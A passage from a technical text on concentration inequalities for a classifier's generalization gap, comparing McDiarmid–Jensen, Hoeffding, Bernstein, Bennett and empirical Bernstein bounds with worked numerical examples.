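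The bound requires a fixed classifier. Jensen's step depends on this as much as McDiarmid's does, because the empirical loss of a trained classifier is not generally an unbiased estimate of its expected loss. Li and colleagues apply the bound to trained networks, which do not meet this condition.

The examples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the new data. If every message in the file of 10,000 appears twice, each independent draw affects two losses. Both terms of the bound then grow by a factor of √2, and the correct limit is 0.0187.

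Finally, the loss of f must lie in an interval of known length M. It does not have to be convex or Lipschitz, so the bound also covers the 0-1 loss.

The bound contains σ(f), which depends on the unknown distribution. Someone who knows only M can use its largest possible value, M/2. At δ = 0.05 this gives a bound of 1.72·M/√n.

### How much Jensen's step loses

The mean of the squared gap exceeds the square of the mean gap by the variance of the gap. Jensen's step is therefore an equality only when the gap is the same in every sample. This happens with a single example and a classifier that always predicts +1 on evenly split labels, because the loss is then 0 or 1, the expected loss is 0.5, and the gap is always 0.5. With two examples, the gap is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.25, while σ/√n is about 0.354.

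In a large sample, the empirical loss is usually close to normally distributed. The mean absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the bound from Jensen's inequality is about 1.25 times the true mean absolute gap.

For the 0-1 loss, Abraham de Moivre found an exact formula for the mean absolute deviation. Let p be the classifier's error rate and S the number of errors in the sample of size n, so that the empirical loss is S/n. *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation* (Elezović, 2026) gives a short proof. Since S has mean np, its expected deviations above and below np are equal, so E|S − np| is twice the expected shortfall, E[max(np − S, 0)].

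Now let S′ be the number of errors among the first n − 1 examples, and let m be np rounded down. The binomial formula gives k·P(S = k) = np·P(S′ = k − 1), so the mean shortfall is

np·(P(S ≤ m) − P(S′ ≤ m − 1)).

The full sample has at most m errors if the first n − 1 examples have at most m − 1, or if they have exactly m and the last prediction is right. The difference in the brackets is therefore (1 − p)·P(S′ = m). Doubling the shortfall and dividing by n gives

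E[gap] = 2p(1 − p)·P(S′ = m).

The mean gap is therefore 2σ² times the probability of one particular error count. Diaconis and Zabell (1991), in *Closed Form Summation for Classical Distributions*, trace the history of this identity and similar formulas for other families of distributions.

If the expected number of errors np is below 1, m = 0 and the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p)^n. The table gives the formula's value for six error rates at n = 10,000.

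| Error rate p | Expected errors | Mean gap | σ/√n | Mean gap divided by σ/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1.81 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.57 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 6.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.86 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.93 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 3.99 × 10⁻³ | 5.00 × 10⁻³ | 0.80 |

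At p = 10⁻⁶, Jensen's bound is about five times the true mean gap. About 99% of samples contain no error and have a gap of 10⁻⁶. Nearly all the others contain one error and have a gap of about 10⁻⁴. These rare samples account for half of the mean gap but 99% of the mean squared gap, because squaring gives more weight to large gaps.

Averaging barely reduces the mean gap at such low error rates. For this classifier, the mean gap is 2p(1 − p) = 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ with one example and 1.98 × 10⁻⁶ with 10,000. Berend and Kontorovich describe two regimes in *A sharp estimate of the binomial mean absolute deviation with applications* (2013). Near p = 0 and p = 1, in the "linear" regime, the mean gap is roughly proportional to the error rate and the rate of correct predictions, respectively. Elsewhere, in the "square root" regime, it behaves like the standard deviation.

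The quality of the normal value depends on the expected number of errors more than on the sample size. In the expansion that Elezović derives, the first relative correction to √(2/π)·σ/√n is approximately

(h(1 − h)/2 − (1 − p(1 − p))/12) / (np(1 − p)),

where h is the distance from np up to the next whole number. In the running example np(1 − p) is 99 and the correction is −0.08%. With small error counts it is larger, and it swings as np passes from one whole number to the next. For n = 10,000, the ratio of the mean gap to σ/√n is 0.74 at one expected error, 0.82 at 1.5 and 0.77 at 2.

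### Limits from below

An upper limit on the mean gap is informative only if the mean gap cannot be much smaller. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, proved that for n ≥ 2 and any error rate between 1/n and 1 − 1/n,

σ/√(2n) ≤ E[gap] ≤ σ/√n.

Jensen's step therefore loses at most a factor of √2 for the 0-1 loss, provided that a sample has on average at least one error and at least one correct prediction. Their proof of the lower limit starts from de Moivre's identity. They square the mean deviation and divide it by p(1 − p). The result rises and then falls between neighbouring multiples of 1/n, so its smallest values lie at those multiples. Comparing these values shows that p = 1/n is the worst case, where the claim becomes 8(n − 1)^(2n−1) ≥ n^(2n−1). The two sides are equal at n = 2, so no smaller factor than √2 works for every n.

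*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) uses the lower limit on the mean deviation to show that an analyst can overfit a test set with one query. The test labels are random, with m equally likely classes. The analyst submits "class 1" for every example and sees only the accuracy. If it is at least 1/m, the analyst keeps this answer, and otherwise changes it to "class 2" throughout. The lower limit implies that the final accuracy on the test set averages at least 1/m + 1/(4√(nm)). With two classes and n = 10,000, this guarantees an advantage of 0.0018 over chance, which disappears on new data. The exact advantage on the test set is the mean gap of a classifier with an error rate of 0.5, which is 0.0040. The paper also proves that no method can gain more than 0.005 from one such query, a limit equal to σ/√n.

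Surrogate losses take many values, so de Moivre's identity does not apply to them. Mattner (2003), in *Mean Absolute Deviations of Sample Means and Minimally Concentrated Binomials*, found the best lower limit that covers every loss with a finite mean. Let D = E|ℓ − R(f)| be the mean absolute deviation of the loss on one example. Then

E[gap] ≥ cₙ·D,

where cₙ·√n is always between 0.707 and 1 and approaches √(2/π) as n grows.

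Mattner's proof reduces the general case to two-valued losses. It replaces each loss above R(f) by the average of all losses above R(f), and each remaining loss by the average of the remaining losses. This leaves D unchanged, and by Jensen's inequality it cannot increase the mean gap. A two-valued loss is a rescaled 0-1 loss, so de Moivre's identity gives its mean gap. The last step is to show that the probability in that identity is smallest when the error rate is at or next to 1/2.

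For a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1, D is 0.25 and σ is 0.289, so the mean gap is at least 0.61 times σ/√n at any sample size. The bound is much weaker for rare errors. In the running example D is 0.0198, and Mattner's lower bound is 0.00016, about a fifth of the true mean gap of 0.00079.

The constant in Jensen's limit leaves some room for improvement. Mattner notes that the smallest constant Cₙ for which E[gap] ≤ Cₙ·σ holds for every distribution was unknown even for n = 2, where it is between 0.577 and 0.707. For n = 10,000, the error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the table gives a lower bound of 0.86/√n on Cₙ, so the best constant could shorten Jensen's term by at most 14%. The 1/√n rate cannot be improved in general. If the variance is infinite, the mean gap shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, by a theorem of Esseen and Janson that Mattner cites.

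### How little the variance matters

These refinements barely change the complete bound. In the running example, replacing σ/√n with the exact mean gap lowers the bound from 0.01323 to 0.01303. The second term dominates, and it does not depend on the variance.

At δ = 0.05 the second term is 1.22·M/√n. Since σ is at most M/2, the first is at most 0.5·M/√n. Removing all variance from the loss would therefore shrink the bound by at most 0.5/1.72, or 29%, and by that much only if the loss started with the largest possible variance. In the running example the variance term accounts for only 7.5% of the bound. Collecting more data does not change these shares, because both terms are proportional to 1/√n.

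A stricter confidence level further reduces the variance term's largest possible share, to 25% at δ = 0.01 and 16% at δ = 10⁻⁶. The variance term can be the larger of the two only if δ exceeds 0.61, and a bound with that δ could fail more often than it holds.

Li and colleagues write the second term with 2LB instead of M, which makes the variance term an even smaller share of the bound. For the logistic loss, 2LB is twice the range, and the variance term is at most 17% of the bound at δ = 0.05. For the exponential loss with scores up to 10, it is at most 2%. They present the bound as a reason to reduce the variance of the empirical loss. Reducing the variance does bring the empirical loss closer to the expected loss, as Chebyshev's inequality shows, but it lowers this bound only slightly.

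If a fixed classifier has the same loss on every example, its empirical loss always equals its expected loss and the gap is zero. McDiarmid's inequality uses the range the user supplies, so with M = 1 and n = 10,000 the bound is still 0.0122.

In the running example, most of the slack comes from McDiarmid's inequality. The mean gap is 0.00079, and by the normal approximation the gap stays below 0.00195 in 95% of samples. The allowance above the mean therefore needs to be only about 0.0012, but McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.0122, ten times as much. Jensen's step overestimates the mean gap by a factor of only 1.25. A better bound has to include the variance in the confidence term, as Bernstein's inequality does, which bounds the gap by about 0.0028 in this example.

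### Comparison with Hoeffding's inequality

At δ = 0.05 the two-sided Hoeffding limit on the gap is √(ln(40)/2)·M/√n, or 1.36·M/√n. The complete bound is smaller only if

σ/M < √(ln(2/δ)/2) − √(ln(1/δ)/2),

which is 0.134 at δ = 0.05. For the 0-1 loss this means an error rate below about 1.8%. The running example qualifies, but the gain is small: 0.0132 against 0.0136, which is worth about as much as 5% more data.

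The next table gives the limits on the gap at δ = 0.05 as multiples of M/√n. The last column is the normal approximation to the true 95% limit.

| σ/M | Complete bound | Hoeffding | Chebyshev | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0995 (running example) | 1.32 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.134 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 2.24 | 0.98 |

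The complete bound ranges from 10% smaller than Hoeffding's, when the variance is zero, to 27% larger. At this confidence level it is never the smallest limit in the table, because Chebyshev's inequality gives a smaller one when σ is small and Hoeffding's does when σ is large. At δ = 0.001 the complete bound is smaller than both, but only for σ between about 0.061·M and 0.091·M, where it improves on Hoeffding's by less than 2%.

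The complete bound's small advantage over Hoeffding's inequality comes from covering one tail instead of two, not from the variance itself. Hoeffding's limit contains ln(2/δ) because it must cover both tails. The complete bound applies McDiarmid's inequality to the absolute gap, which needs only an upper limit, so it keeps ln(1/δ) but adds a σ/√n term.

Often the only concern is that the classifier performs worse on new data than on the sample. One-sided Hoeffding then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

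R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

which is the second term of the complete bound on its own. For this purpose the variance term only makes the bound worse, whatever the value of σ.

### Where the combination is useful

Bounding the mean gap is unnecessary for a single average, because Hoeffding's inequality already covers that case, but it helps with quantities that are not averages. Berend and Kontorovich apply the same two steps to estimating the probabilities of k categories from n independent draws. Let J be the total error, the sum over all categories of the absolute difference between observed frequency and true probability.

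Replacing one draw lowers one frequency by 1/n and raises another by 1/n, so it changes J by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality then limits J − E[J] to √(2·ln(1/δ)/n). For the mean, Jensen's inequality shows that a category with probability pⱼ contributes at most √(pⱼ/n). The sum of the k square roots √pⱼ is at most √k, so with probability at least 1 − δ

J ≤ √(k/n) + √(2·ln(1/δ)/n).

With 100 categories, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.100 + 0.024, or about 0.124. Jensen's bound on the mean of J supplies the first term, which is 80% of the total. If the 100 categories are equally likely, each frequency behaves like the error rate in the running example, and the true mean of J is 0.079. A cruder method, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to each category and adds up the probabilities of failure, gives a bound of 2.04. This is useless because J can never exceed 2.

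With infinitely many categories, the sum of the terms √(pⱼ/n) can be infinite even though J is at most 2. Berend and Kontorovich therefore use the linear bound 2pⱼ for every category with probability below 1/n, and keep √(pⱼ/n) for the others. The resulting upper bound on E[J] is always finite and tends to zero as n grows, although for some distributions it does so arbitrarily slowly. They also prove that E[J] is at least a quarter of this bound, minus 1/√n.

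## Bernstein's inequality: variance in the confidence term

McDiarmid's inequality is loose because its proof uses the largest variance that the range allows. Bernstein's inequality, which goes back to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, keeps the true variance. For a fixed classifier and independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ σ(f)·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n) + M·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

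The same bound applies to R̂(f) − R(f). In the running example, the variance term (with σ) is 0.0024 and the range term (with M) is 0.0001.

### The derivation

Let Z be the deviation of one loss ℓ from its mean R(f). We use Z = R(f) − ℓ to bound how far the empirical risk falls below the true risk, and Z = ℓ − R(f) to bound how far it rises above it. In both cases Z has mean zero and variance σ², and Z ≤ b for some b ≤ M.

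As in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma, let K(t) be the logarithm of E[e^(tZ)], so that K″(t) is the variance of Z under the modified distribution, which weights each value z in proportion to e^(tz). That proof limits K″(t) by M²/4. Maurer (2012), in *Thermodynamics and concentration*, limits it through the original variance instead:

K″(t) ≤ e^(tb)·σ².

A variance is never larger than the mean square around zero, so K″(t) is at most E[Z²·e^(tZ)]/E[e^(tZ)]. The denominator is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality, because Z has mean zero. In the numerator, e^(tZ) is at most e^(tb).

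The factor e^(tb) bounds the extra weight that the modified distribution gives to errors, and it can be small. In the running example the best t is about 0.23, so the factor is 1.26. The variance under the modified distribution is 1.25 times the original, while Hoeffding's lemma allows for 25 times.

Integrating twice from zero, where K and K′ vanish, gives

K(t) ≤ σ²·(e^(tb) − 1 − tb)/b².

A simpler expression makes the rest of the calculation easier. For x between 0 and 3, the series for e^x − 1 − x consists of the terms x^k/k! from k = 2 onwards. Since k! is at least 2·3^(k−2), the sum is at most (x²/2)·(1 + x/3 + (x/3)² + …), which equals x²/(2(1 − x/3)). With x = tb, this gives

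E[e^(tZ)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/(2(1 − tb/3))) for 0 < t < 3/b.

Seldin and *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials* (2026) reach the same line by applying the series directly to e^(tZ).

Now multiply over the n independent examples, as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Chernoff's method then gives

P(average of Z ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ntε + nt²σ²/(2(1 − tb/3))).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε yields

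ε = ln(1/δ)/(nt) + tσ²/(2(1 − tb/3)).

Every t between 0 and 3/b gives a valid limit, and it remains to find the smallest. Let s = t/(1 − tb/3), which means that 1/t = 1/s + b/3. Then

ε = ln(1/δ)/(ns) + sσ²/2 + b·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

Only the first two terms depend on s, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This occurs at s = √(2·ln(1/δ)/n)/σ, where the sum is σ√(2·ln(1/δ)/n). Substituting M for b completes the proof. The best t depends only on σ, b, n and δ, so we can fix it before seeing the sample, as the argument requires.

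Names vary in the literature. Maurer and Pontil, for instance, state this same result as Bennett's inequality.

### Why the position of σ matters

The variance hardly affects the Lipschitz–McDiarmid–Jensen bound, because the larger of its two terms does not contain σ. In Bernstein's inequality, σ multiplies √ln(1/δ), so the variance scales the main term. The term without σ shrinks like 1/n, much faster than the main term, which shrinks like 1/√n.

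Halving the standard deviation in the running example would reduce the Lipschitz–McDiarmid–Jensen bound by 4% and the two-sided Bernstein bound by 48%. With zero variance, the Bernstein bound would be 0.0001.

Maurer and Pontil observe that, for large n, Bernstein's limit is about 2σ/M times Hoeffding's. This ratio is a fifth in the running example, where Hoeffding's inequality would need about 231,000 examples to match the limit that Bernstein's gives with 10,000.

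The gain is greatest for accurate classifiers, because σ² is at most R(f)·(M − R(f)). If the expected loss is of order 1/n, both terms of the bound are also of order 1/n, which Seldin calls a fast convergence rate.

Chebyshev's inequality also multiplies σ by a function of δ, but its limit grows much faster than Bernstein's as δ falls. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 multiplies Chebyshev's limit by 22, but in the running example it raises Bernstein's two-sided limit only from 0.0028 to 0.0048.

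The next table compares the two-sided bounds for the 0-1 loss at δ = 0.05. The two-sided form of Bernstein's inequality has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

| Error rate | n | Lipschitz–McDiarmid–Jensen | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Range term within Bernstein | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.0132 | 0.0136 | 0.0028 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0.0172 | 0.0136 | 0.0137 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
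| 1% | 10 | 0.418 | 0.429 | 0.208 | 0.123 | 0.062 |

At an error rate of 50%, the variance is at its maximum, the value Hoeffding's bound uses (*Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds*, 2026). Bernstein's variance term then equals Hoeffding's bound, and the range term makes Bernstein's bound slightly worse.

Bernstein's limit is smaller than Hoeffding's limit h whenever σ/M is below 1/2 − h/(3M). With 10,000 examples, this holds for every error rate up to 43%, and with 10 examples, up to 15%. Using the variance therefore rarely gives a larger limit, except for classifiers close to guessing.

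With only 10 examples, the range term makes up 59% of Bernstein's bound. The normal approximation is also unreliable at this sample size. About 90% of such samples contain no error and nearly all the others contain exactly one, so the true 95% limit is 0.09. For the 0-1 loss at this δ, the range term exceeds the variance term only when nσ² is below 0.2, which means the sample contains fewer than about 0.2 errors on average. For a loss with a large range, the range term can matter at any realistic n.

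The variance term is also close to the best possible. In the running example, Bernstein's limit is 1.45 times the normal approximation, mostly because it uses a factor of √(2·ln 40) = 2.72 where the normal approximation uses 1.96. This excess shrinks at stricter confidence levels, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ the two factors are 5.39 and 4.89. *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (2026) notes that the inequality is sharp for moderate deviations when its constant approaches the true variance. Moderate deviations span many standard deviations of the average but still shrink to zero as n grows.

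### Bennett's inequality and rare events

The derivation lost a little when it replaced e^x − 1 − x with a simpler expression. George Bennett's inequality of 1962 keeps the original. The best t is then ln(1 + bε/σ²)/b, and

P(average of Z ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−(nσ²/b²)·H(bε/σ²)), where H(u) = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) − u.

This makes little difference for ordinary deviations. In the running example, Bennett's inequality lowers the two-sided limit only from 0.00283 to 0.00282, but with 10 examples it lowers the limit from 0.208 to 0.176.

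The difference is large for very rare events. A common way to state Bernstein's inequality uses t = ε/(σ² + bε/3), which gives the tail formula

P(average of Z ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2σ² + 2bε/3)).

In the earlier example, a classifier with an error rate of 1% gets at least 10 of 20 examples wrong with probability 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Bernstein's tail formula with b = 1 bounds this probability by 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, the Kearns–Saul refinement of Hoeffding's inequality by 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Bennett's inequality by 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. Kearns–Saul is much tighter than Bernstein here, but in the running example its ordinary one-sided limit is 0.0080, about three times Bernstein's 0.0025.

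The Kearns–Saul refinement gives a weaker bound there because it needs one constant that works for every t. Esposito and colleagues point out that the worst case is a modified error rate of 1 − p, which is 99% in the running example. The constant is then 0.107, eleven times the variance. Bernstein's inequality instead uses a limit on the variance that grows with t, and t is small at an ordinary confidence level, so the limit stays low.

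For the 0-1 loss at such levels, Bernstein's inequality has little advantage over the Chernoff bound, which also gives 0.0025 in the running example. Seldin's textbook covers the kl inequality, which extends the Chernoff bound to all losses between 0 and 1. It compares the loss with a 0-1 loss that has the same mean, so it makes no use of the loss's variance when that is smaller than the 0-1 loss's. If a classifier's loss is always exactly 1/2, the kl inequality with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 allows a gap of 0.0122 in one direction, while Bernstein's inequality allows 0.0001. The variance can therefore provide information that the mean does not for surrogate losses, which take many values.

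### When the classifier looks too good

The bound is easier to obtain when R(f) > R̂(f), the case in which a classifier looks better than it is. Here Z = R(f) − ℓ, which is at most R(f) because losses are never negative, so the range term becomes R(f)·ln(1/δ)/(3n). The loss needs finite variance but no upper limit.

Using the one-directional range helps most with the exponential loss. With scores up to 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the ordinary range term is 2.2, while a classifier that gives every input a score of zero has a loss of only 1. If the expected loss is 0.6, the one-directional range term is 0.00006.

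In the earlier example of the exponential loss, with margins that are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the loss has variance 0.632. Bernstein's inequality shows that, with probability 0.95, the expected loss exceeds the empirical loss by at most 0.0195. The inequality of Eshima and colleagues gave 0.0245 because it contains the mean square of the loss in place of the variance. Their inequality is still the one to use when the variance is infinite. Maurer had already proved its finite-variance form in 2012 for bounded functions, including those that are not averages.

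For some losses the range term disappears altogether. Another of Maurer's theorems implies that, for a loss between 0 and M with R(f) at most M/2,

P(R(f) − R̂(f) > ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2·R(f)·(M − R(f)))).

Under the 0-1 loss, R(f)·(M − R(f)) is the variance itself. Any fixed classifier with an error rate of at most 50% therefore satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ σ(f)·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n).

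The modified distribution now gives errors less weight instead of more, so the modified error rate falls from R(f) towards zero as t grows. If R(f) is below 50%, this lowers the variance, so K″(t) never exceeds σ².

In the opposite direction, a few large losses can push the empirical loss far above its mean, so the range term has to stay. This matters when comparing several classifiers, because a good one might look bad by chance.

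### Functions other than averages

Variance-sensitive versions of McDiarmid's inequality also cover any function g of independent inputs. In place of the constants cₖ they use conditional variances. Fix all inputs except input k, draw input k at random, and take the variance of g. Call the result σₖ²(g). It can depend on the values of the fixed inputs. Let V be the largest value that the sum σ₁²(g) + … + σₙ²(g) takes over all possible values of the inputs, and let b limit how far g can exceed its mean over any one input. Maurer's 2012 theorem then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

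g ≤ E[g] + √(2V·ln(1/δ)) + b·ln(1/δ)/3.

If changing the kth input changes g by at most cₖ, the conditional variance of g given the other inputs is at most cₖ²/4, so the term with V is never larger than McDiarmid's. For the empirical loss, V is σ²/n and b is at most M/n, and the theorem becomes Bernstein's inequality. Maurer credits McDiarmid with an earlier result of this type.

The proof uses the entropy method, which Maurer presents in the language of statistical physics. It reweights whole samples in proportion to e^(tg) and uses relative entropy to measure how far the reweighted distribution is from the original. That relative entropy is at most the sum of the entropies that come from varying one input at a time, averaged over the reweighted distribution. This reduces the problem to single inputs, where the bound e^(tb)·σₖ²(g) on the modified variance applies as before.

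With this theorem, one can repair the derivation by Li and colleagues for a fixed classifier by changing a single step. Let g be the gap |R̂(f) − R(f)|. Taking an absolute value cannot increase a variance, so V is at most σ²/n. Jensen's inequality still bounds the mean gap, and the result is

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ σ/√n + σ·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n) + M·ln(1/δ)/(3n).

In the running example this is 0.0035, compared with 0.0132 from the original derivation, and 97% of it is now proportional to σ. For a fixed classifier, a bound of this form supports the advice to reduce the variance of the loss, which the original bound hardly does. The two-sided Bernstein inequality is still tighter, at 0.0028, so there is no reason to use the repaired version for a plain average.

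A Bernstein-type inequality is more useful for quantities such as J, the total error in estimating the probabilities of k categories. For J, McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.0245 to the mean at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If one of 100 categories has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, replacing a draw with a new one almost always gives the same category. V is then at most 0.04/n, and the amount added to the mean drops to 0.0051. The mean is at most 0.0109, so the bound on J falls from 0.035 to 0.016.

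*On the method of typical bounded differences* treats the general case where input k takes one particular value with probability 1 − pₖ and pₖ is small. Roughly pₖcₖ² then replaces McDiarmid's cₖ²/4. The result is almost tight for sums of 0-1 variables.

These inequalities require more knowledge than McDiarmid's, whose constants cₖ usually follow from the definition of g alone. They also need upper bounds on the conditional variances, which depend on the distribution of the inputs. In the example with J, one has to know that a single category has probability at least 0.99. For an ordinary average, one needs an upper bound on σ, which in practice has to come from the sample.

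V is also difficult to use because it is a maximum over all possible inputs, including very unlikely ones. Consider again the number of triangles in a random graph, now with 1,000 points and a link probability of 0.1. A new link typically creates about 10 triangles, but it creates 998 in the complete graph, where every pair is linked. V is about 9,000 times the average of the summed conditional variances because the maximum occurs in a graph that will practically never appear.

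The average of the summed conditional variances would be a more natural quantity than V. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of g by this average, with equality for sums. Maurer (2017), in *A Bernstein-type inequality for functions of bounded interaction*, proves a bound that replaces V with this average and adds a correction term. The correction measures how much the effect of one input on g depends on the other inputs, and it vanishes for sums. The theorem is therefore best suited to functions that behave almost like averages. *Empirical bounds for functions with weak interactions* (2018) builds on this theorem and finds that the Efron–Stein inequality is very sharp for such functions.

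For triangle counts, which have strong interactions, the typical-differences approach combines the probabilities pₖ with the typical effect of a link instead of the largest. For a graph with m points, this lowers the smallest link probability for which the method works from about m^(−2/3) to about m^(−4/5).

The limit b on single changes can also be relaxed. *Convergence and Concentration of Empirical Measures under Wasserstein Distance* (2018) proves a version of McDiarmid's inequality for functions with unbounded changes, provided that the moments of those changes satisfy Bernstein's condition. In its classical form for a variable Z, the condition requires E|Z|^k to be at most k!·σ²·b^(k−2)/2 for every k ≥ 2. This is nearly the same as being sub-exponential, which Maurer and Pontil assume in their 2021 inequality. Their inequality has the same shape as Bernstein's, with a normal-type tail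 for small deviations and an exponential tail for large ones, but its constants are larger. In the running example, its limit is three times Bernstein's one-sided limit. Bernstein's inequality is the better choice when the loss is bounded and its variance is known.

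## Replacing the unknown variance with the sample variance

Bernstein's inequality contains σ(f), which is unknown in practice. Replacing it with the sample variance V_n(f), with no other change, breaks the guarantee. Suppose we test a fixed classifier with an error rate of 1% on 200 messages, with δ = 0.05. About 13% of such samples contain no error, so V_n(f) is zero and Bernstein's one-sided limit shrinks to its range term, 0.0050. The true gap in those samples is 0.01, so the bound fails in at least 13% of samples instead of at most 5%. The sample variance tends to be too small in the same samples where the observed error rate is too low, and a valid bound has to allow for that.

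### The empirical Bernstein bound

Maurer and Pontil proved a bound that makes this allowance. For a fixed classifier and independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √(2V_n(f)·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7M·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from the sample except the range M and the chosen δ. Audibert and colleagues had already published a similar result with slightly worse constants.

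The same bound holds in the other direction. Applying each bound at confidence δ/2 covers both directions at once and changes ln(2/δ) to ln(4/δ). *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives this two-sided form as one way to report a model's performance. In the running example, a sample with 100 errors in 10,000 has V_n = 0.0099, and the two-sided limit is 0.0029 + 0.0010, or about 0.0040. Hoeffding's limit is 0.0136, and Bernstein's with the true σ is 0.0028.

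The larger range term matters more when the sample is small or the classifier is poor. With 10,000 examples and the 0-1 loss, the two-sided bound is tighter than Hoeffding's for observed error rates up to about 23%, compared with 43% for Bernstein's inequality with known σ. With 58 examples or fewer, the two-sided bound is looser than Hoeffding's even when every observed loss is the same.

### The proof

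The proof has to show that V_n is rarely much smaller than σ². McDiarmid's inequality is too weak for this. The losses lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one changes V_n by at most 1/n. In the running example, at δ = 0.05, the inequality therefore gives only σ² ≤ V_n + 0.0122, while σ² itself is 0.0099.

Maurer and Pontil use a finer property of Z = n·V_n. Let cₖ be the mean of all the losses except ℓₖ. With those other losses held fixed, Z equals (ℓₖ − cₖ)² plus a constant. Replacing ℓₖ can therefore reduce Z by at most (ℓₖ − cₖ)², with equality when the new loss equals cₖ. This reduction never exceeds 1.

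The difference ℓₖ − cₖ is n/(n − 1) times ℓₖ − R̂(f), so the n possible reductions sum to n/(n − 1) times Z. None of them exceeds 1, so their squares sum to at most the same amount. Maurer and Pontil obtain the same bound using a lemma on conditional expectations.

Functions with these two properties are called self-bounding: they can be sensitive to their inputs only when their own value is large. For such a function, with a = n/(n − 1), an earlier theorem by Maurer gives

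P(E[Z] − Z > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2a·E[Z])).

Here E[Z] = nσ². Setting t = ns gives a limit on how far the sample variance falls short:

P(σ² − V_n > s) ≤ exp(−(n − 1)s²/(2σ²)).

In the running example, the shortfall is at most 0.0024 with probability 0.95, a fifth of what McDiarmid's inequality allows.

The limit still contains σ on both sides. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

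σ² − σ·√(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) ≤ V_n.

Completing the square gives

σ ≤ √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n − 1))) + √(V_n + ln(1/δ)/(2(n − 1))).

Since √(a + b) is at most √a + √b, this simplifies to

σ ≤ √V_n + √(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

The last step combines this limit on σ with Bernstein's inequality. Each fails with probability at most δ/2, so both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting the limit on σ into Bernstein's variance term adds at most 2·ln(2/δ)/(n − 1) to the bound. Bernstein's range term is at most ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), so the two sum to at most 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). Six sevenths of this total comes from estimating the variance.

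We can avoid part of this increase by skipping the simplifications. With δ/2 = 0.025 in the running example, the simplified limit on σ is 0.127 and the unsimplified limit is 0.114, while the true σ is 0.0995. The two-sided bound also needs only one limit on σ for both directions. If we allot δ/3 to that limit and δ/3 to each tail, and keep the unsimplified form, the two-sided bound falls from 0.0040 to 0.0034.

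### Why the range must still be known

We can estimate σ from the sample, but not the bound M on the loss. Suppose a loss is 1,000,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1, but 99% of samples of 10,000 examples contain only zero losses. The empirical loss and V_n are both zero for those samples, which therefore give no evidence of the large loss.

*Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) proves an empirical Bernstein inequality for unbounded quantities. It replaces the range with a weaker assumption, a known upper limit on E[e^(u(ℓ − R(f)))] for all u in some interval around zero. This covers, for example, the logistic loss with unbounded scores, if we know something about the tails of the scores.

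### Avoiding a separate estimate of the variance

Splitting δ between two statements makes Maurer and Pontil's interval wider than necessary even for very large samples. As n grows, √n times its half-width tends to σ√(2·ln(4/δ)), while the limit for Bernstein's inequality is σ√(2·ln(2/δ)). At δ = 0.05 the first limit is 9% larger. An empirical bound is called sharp if it has the same limit as the bound with known variance.

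Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give a sharp interval that needs no separate statement about σ. Their method goes through the losses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one at a time. Before looking at ℓᵢ, we choose a centre cᵢ, for example the mean of the earlier losses, and a weight λᵢ between 0 and 1. The proof rests on an inequality for plain numbers, due to Fan and colleagues. For every y ≥ −1,

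e^(λy − ψ(λ)y²) ≤ 1 + λy, where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Take y = cᵢ − ℓᵢ and average over ℓᵢ. The right-hand side becomes 1 + λᵢ(cᵢ − R(f)), which is at most e^(λᵢ(cᵢ − R(f))). Moving this factor to the left gives

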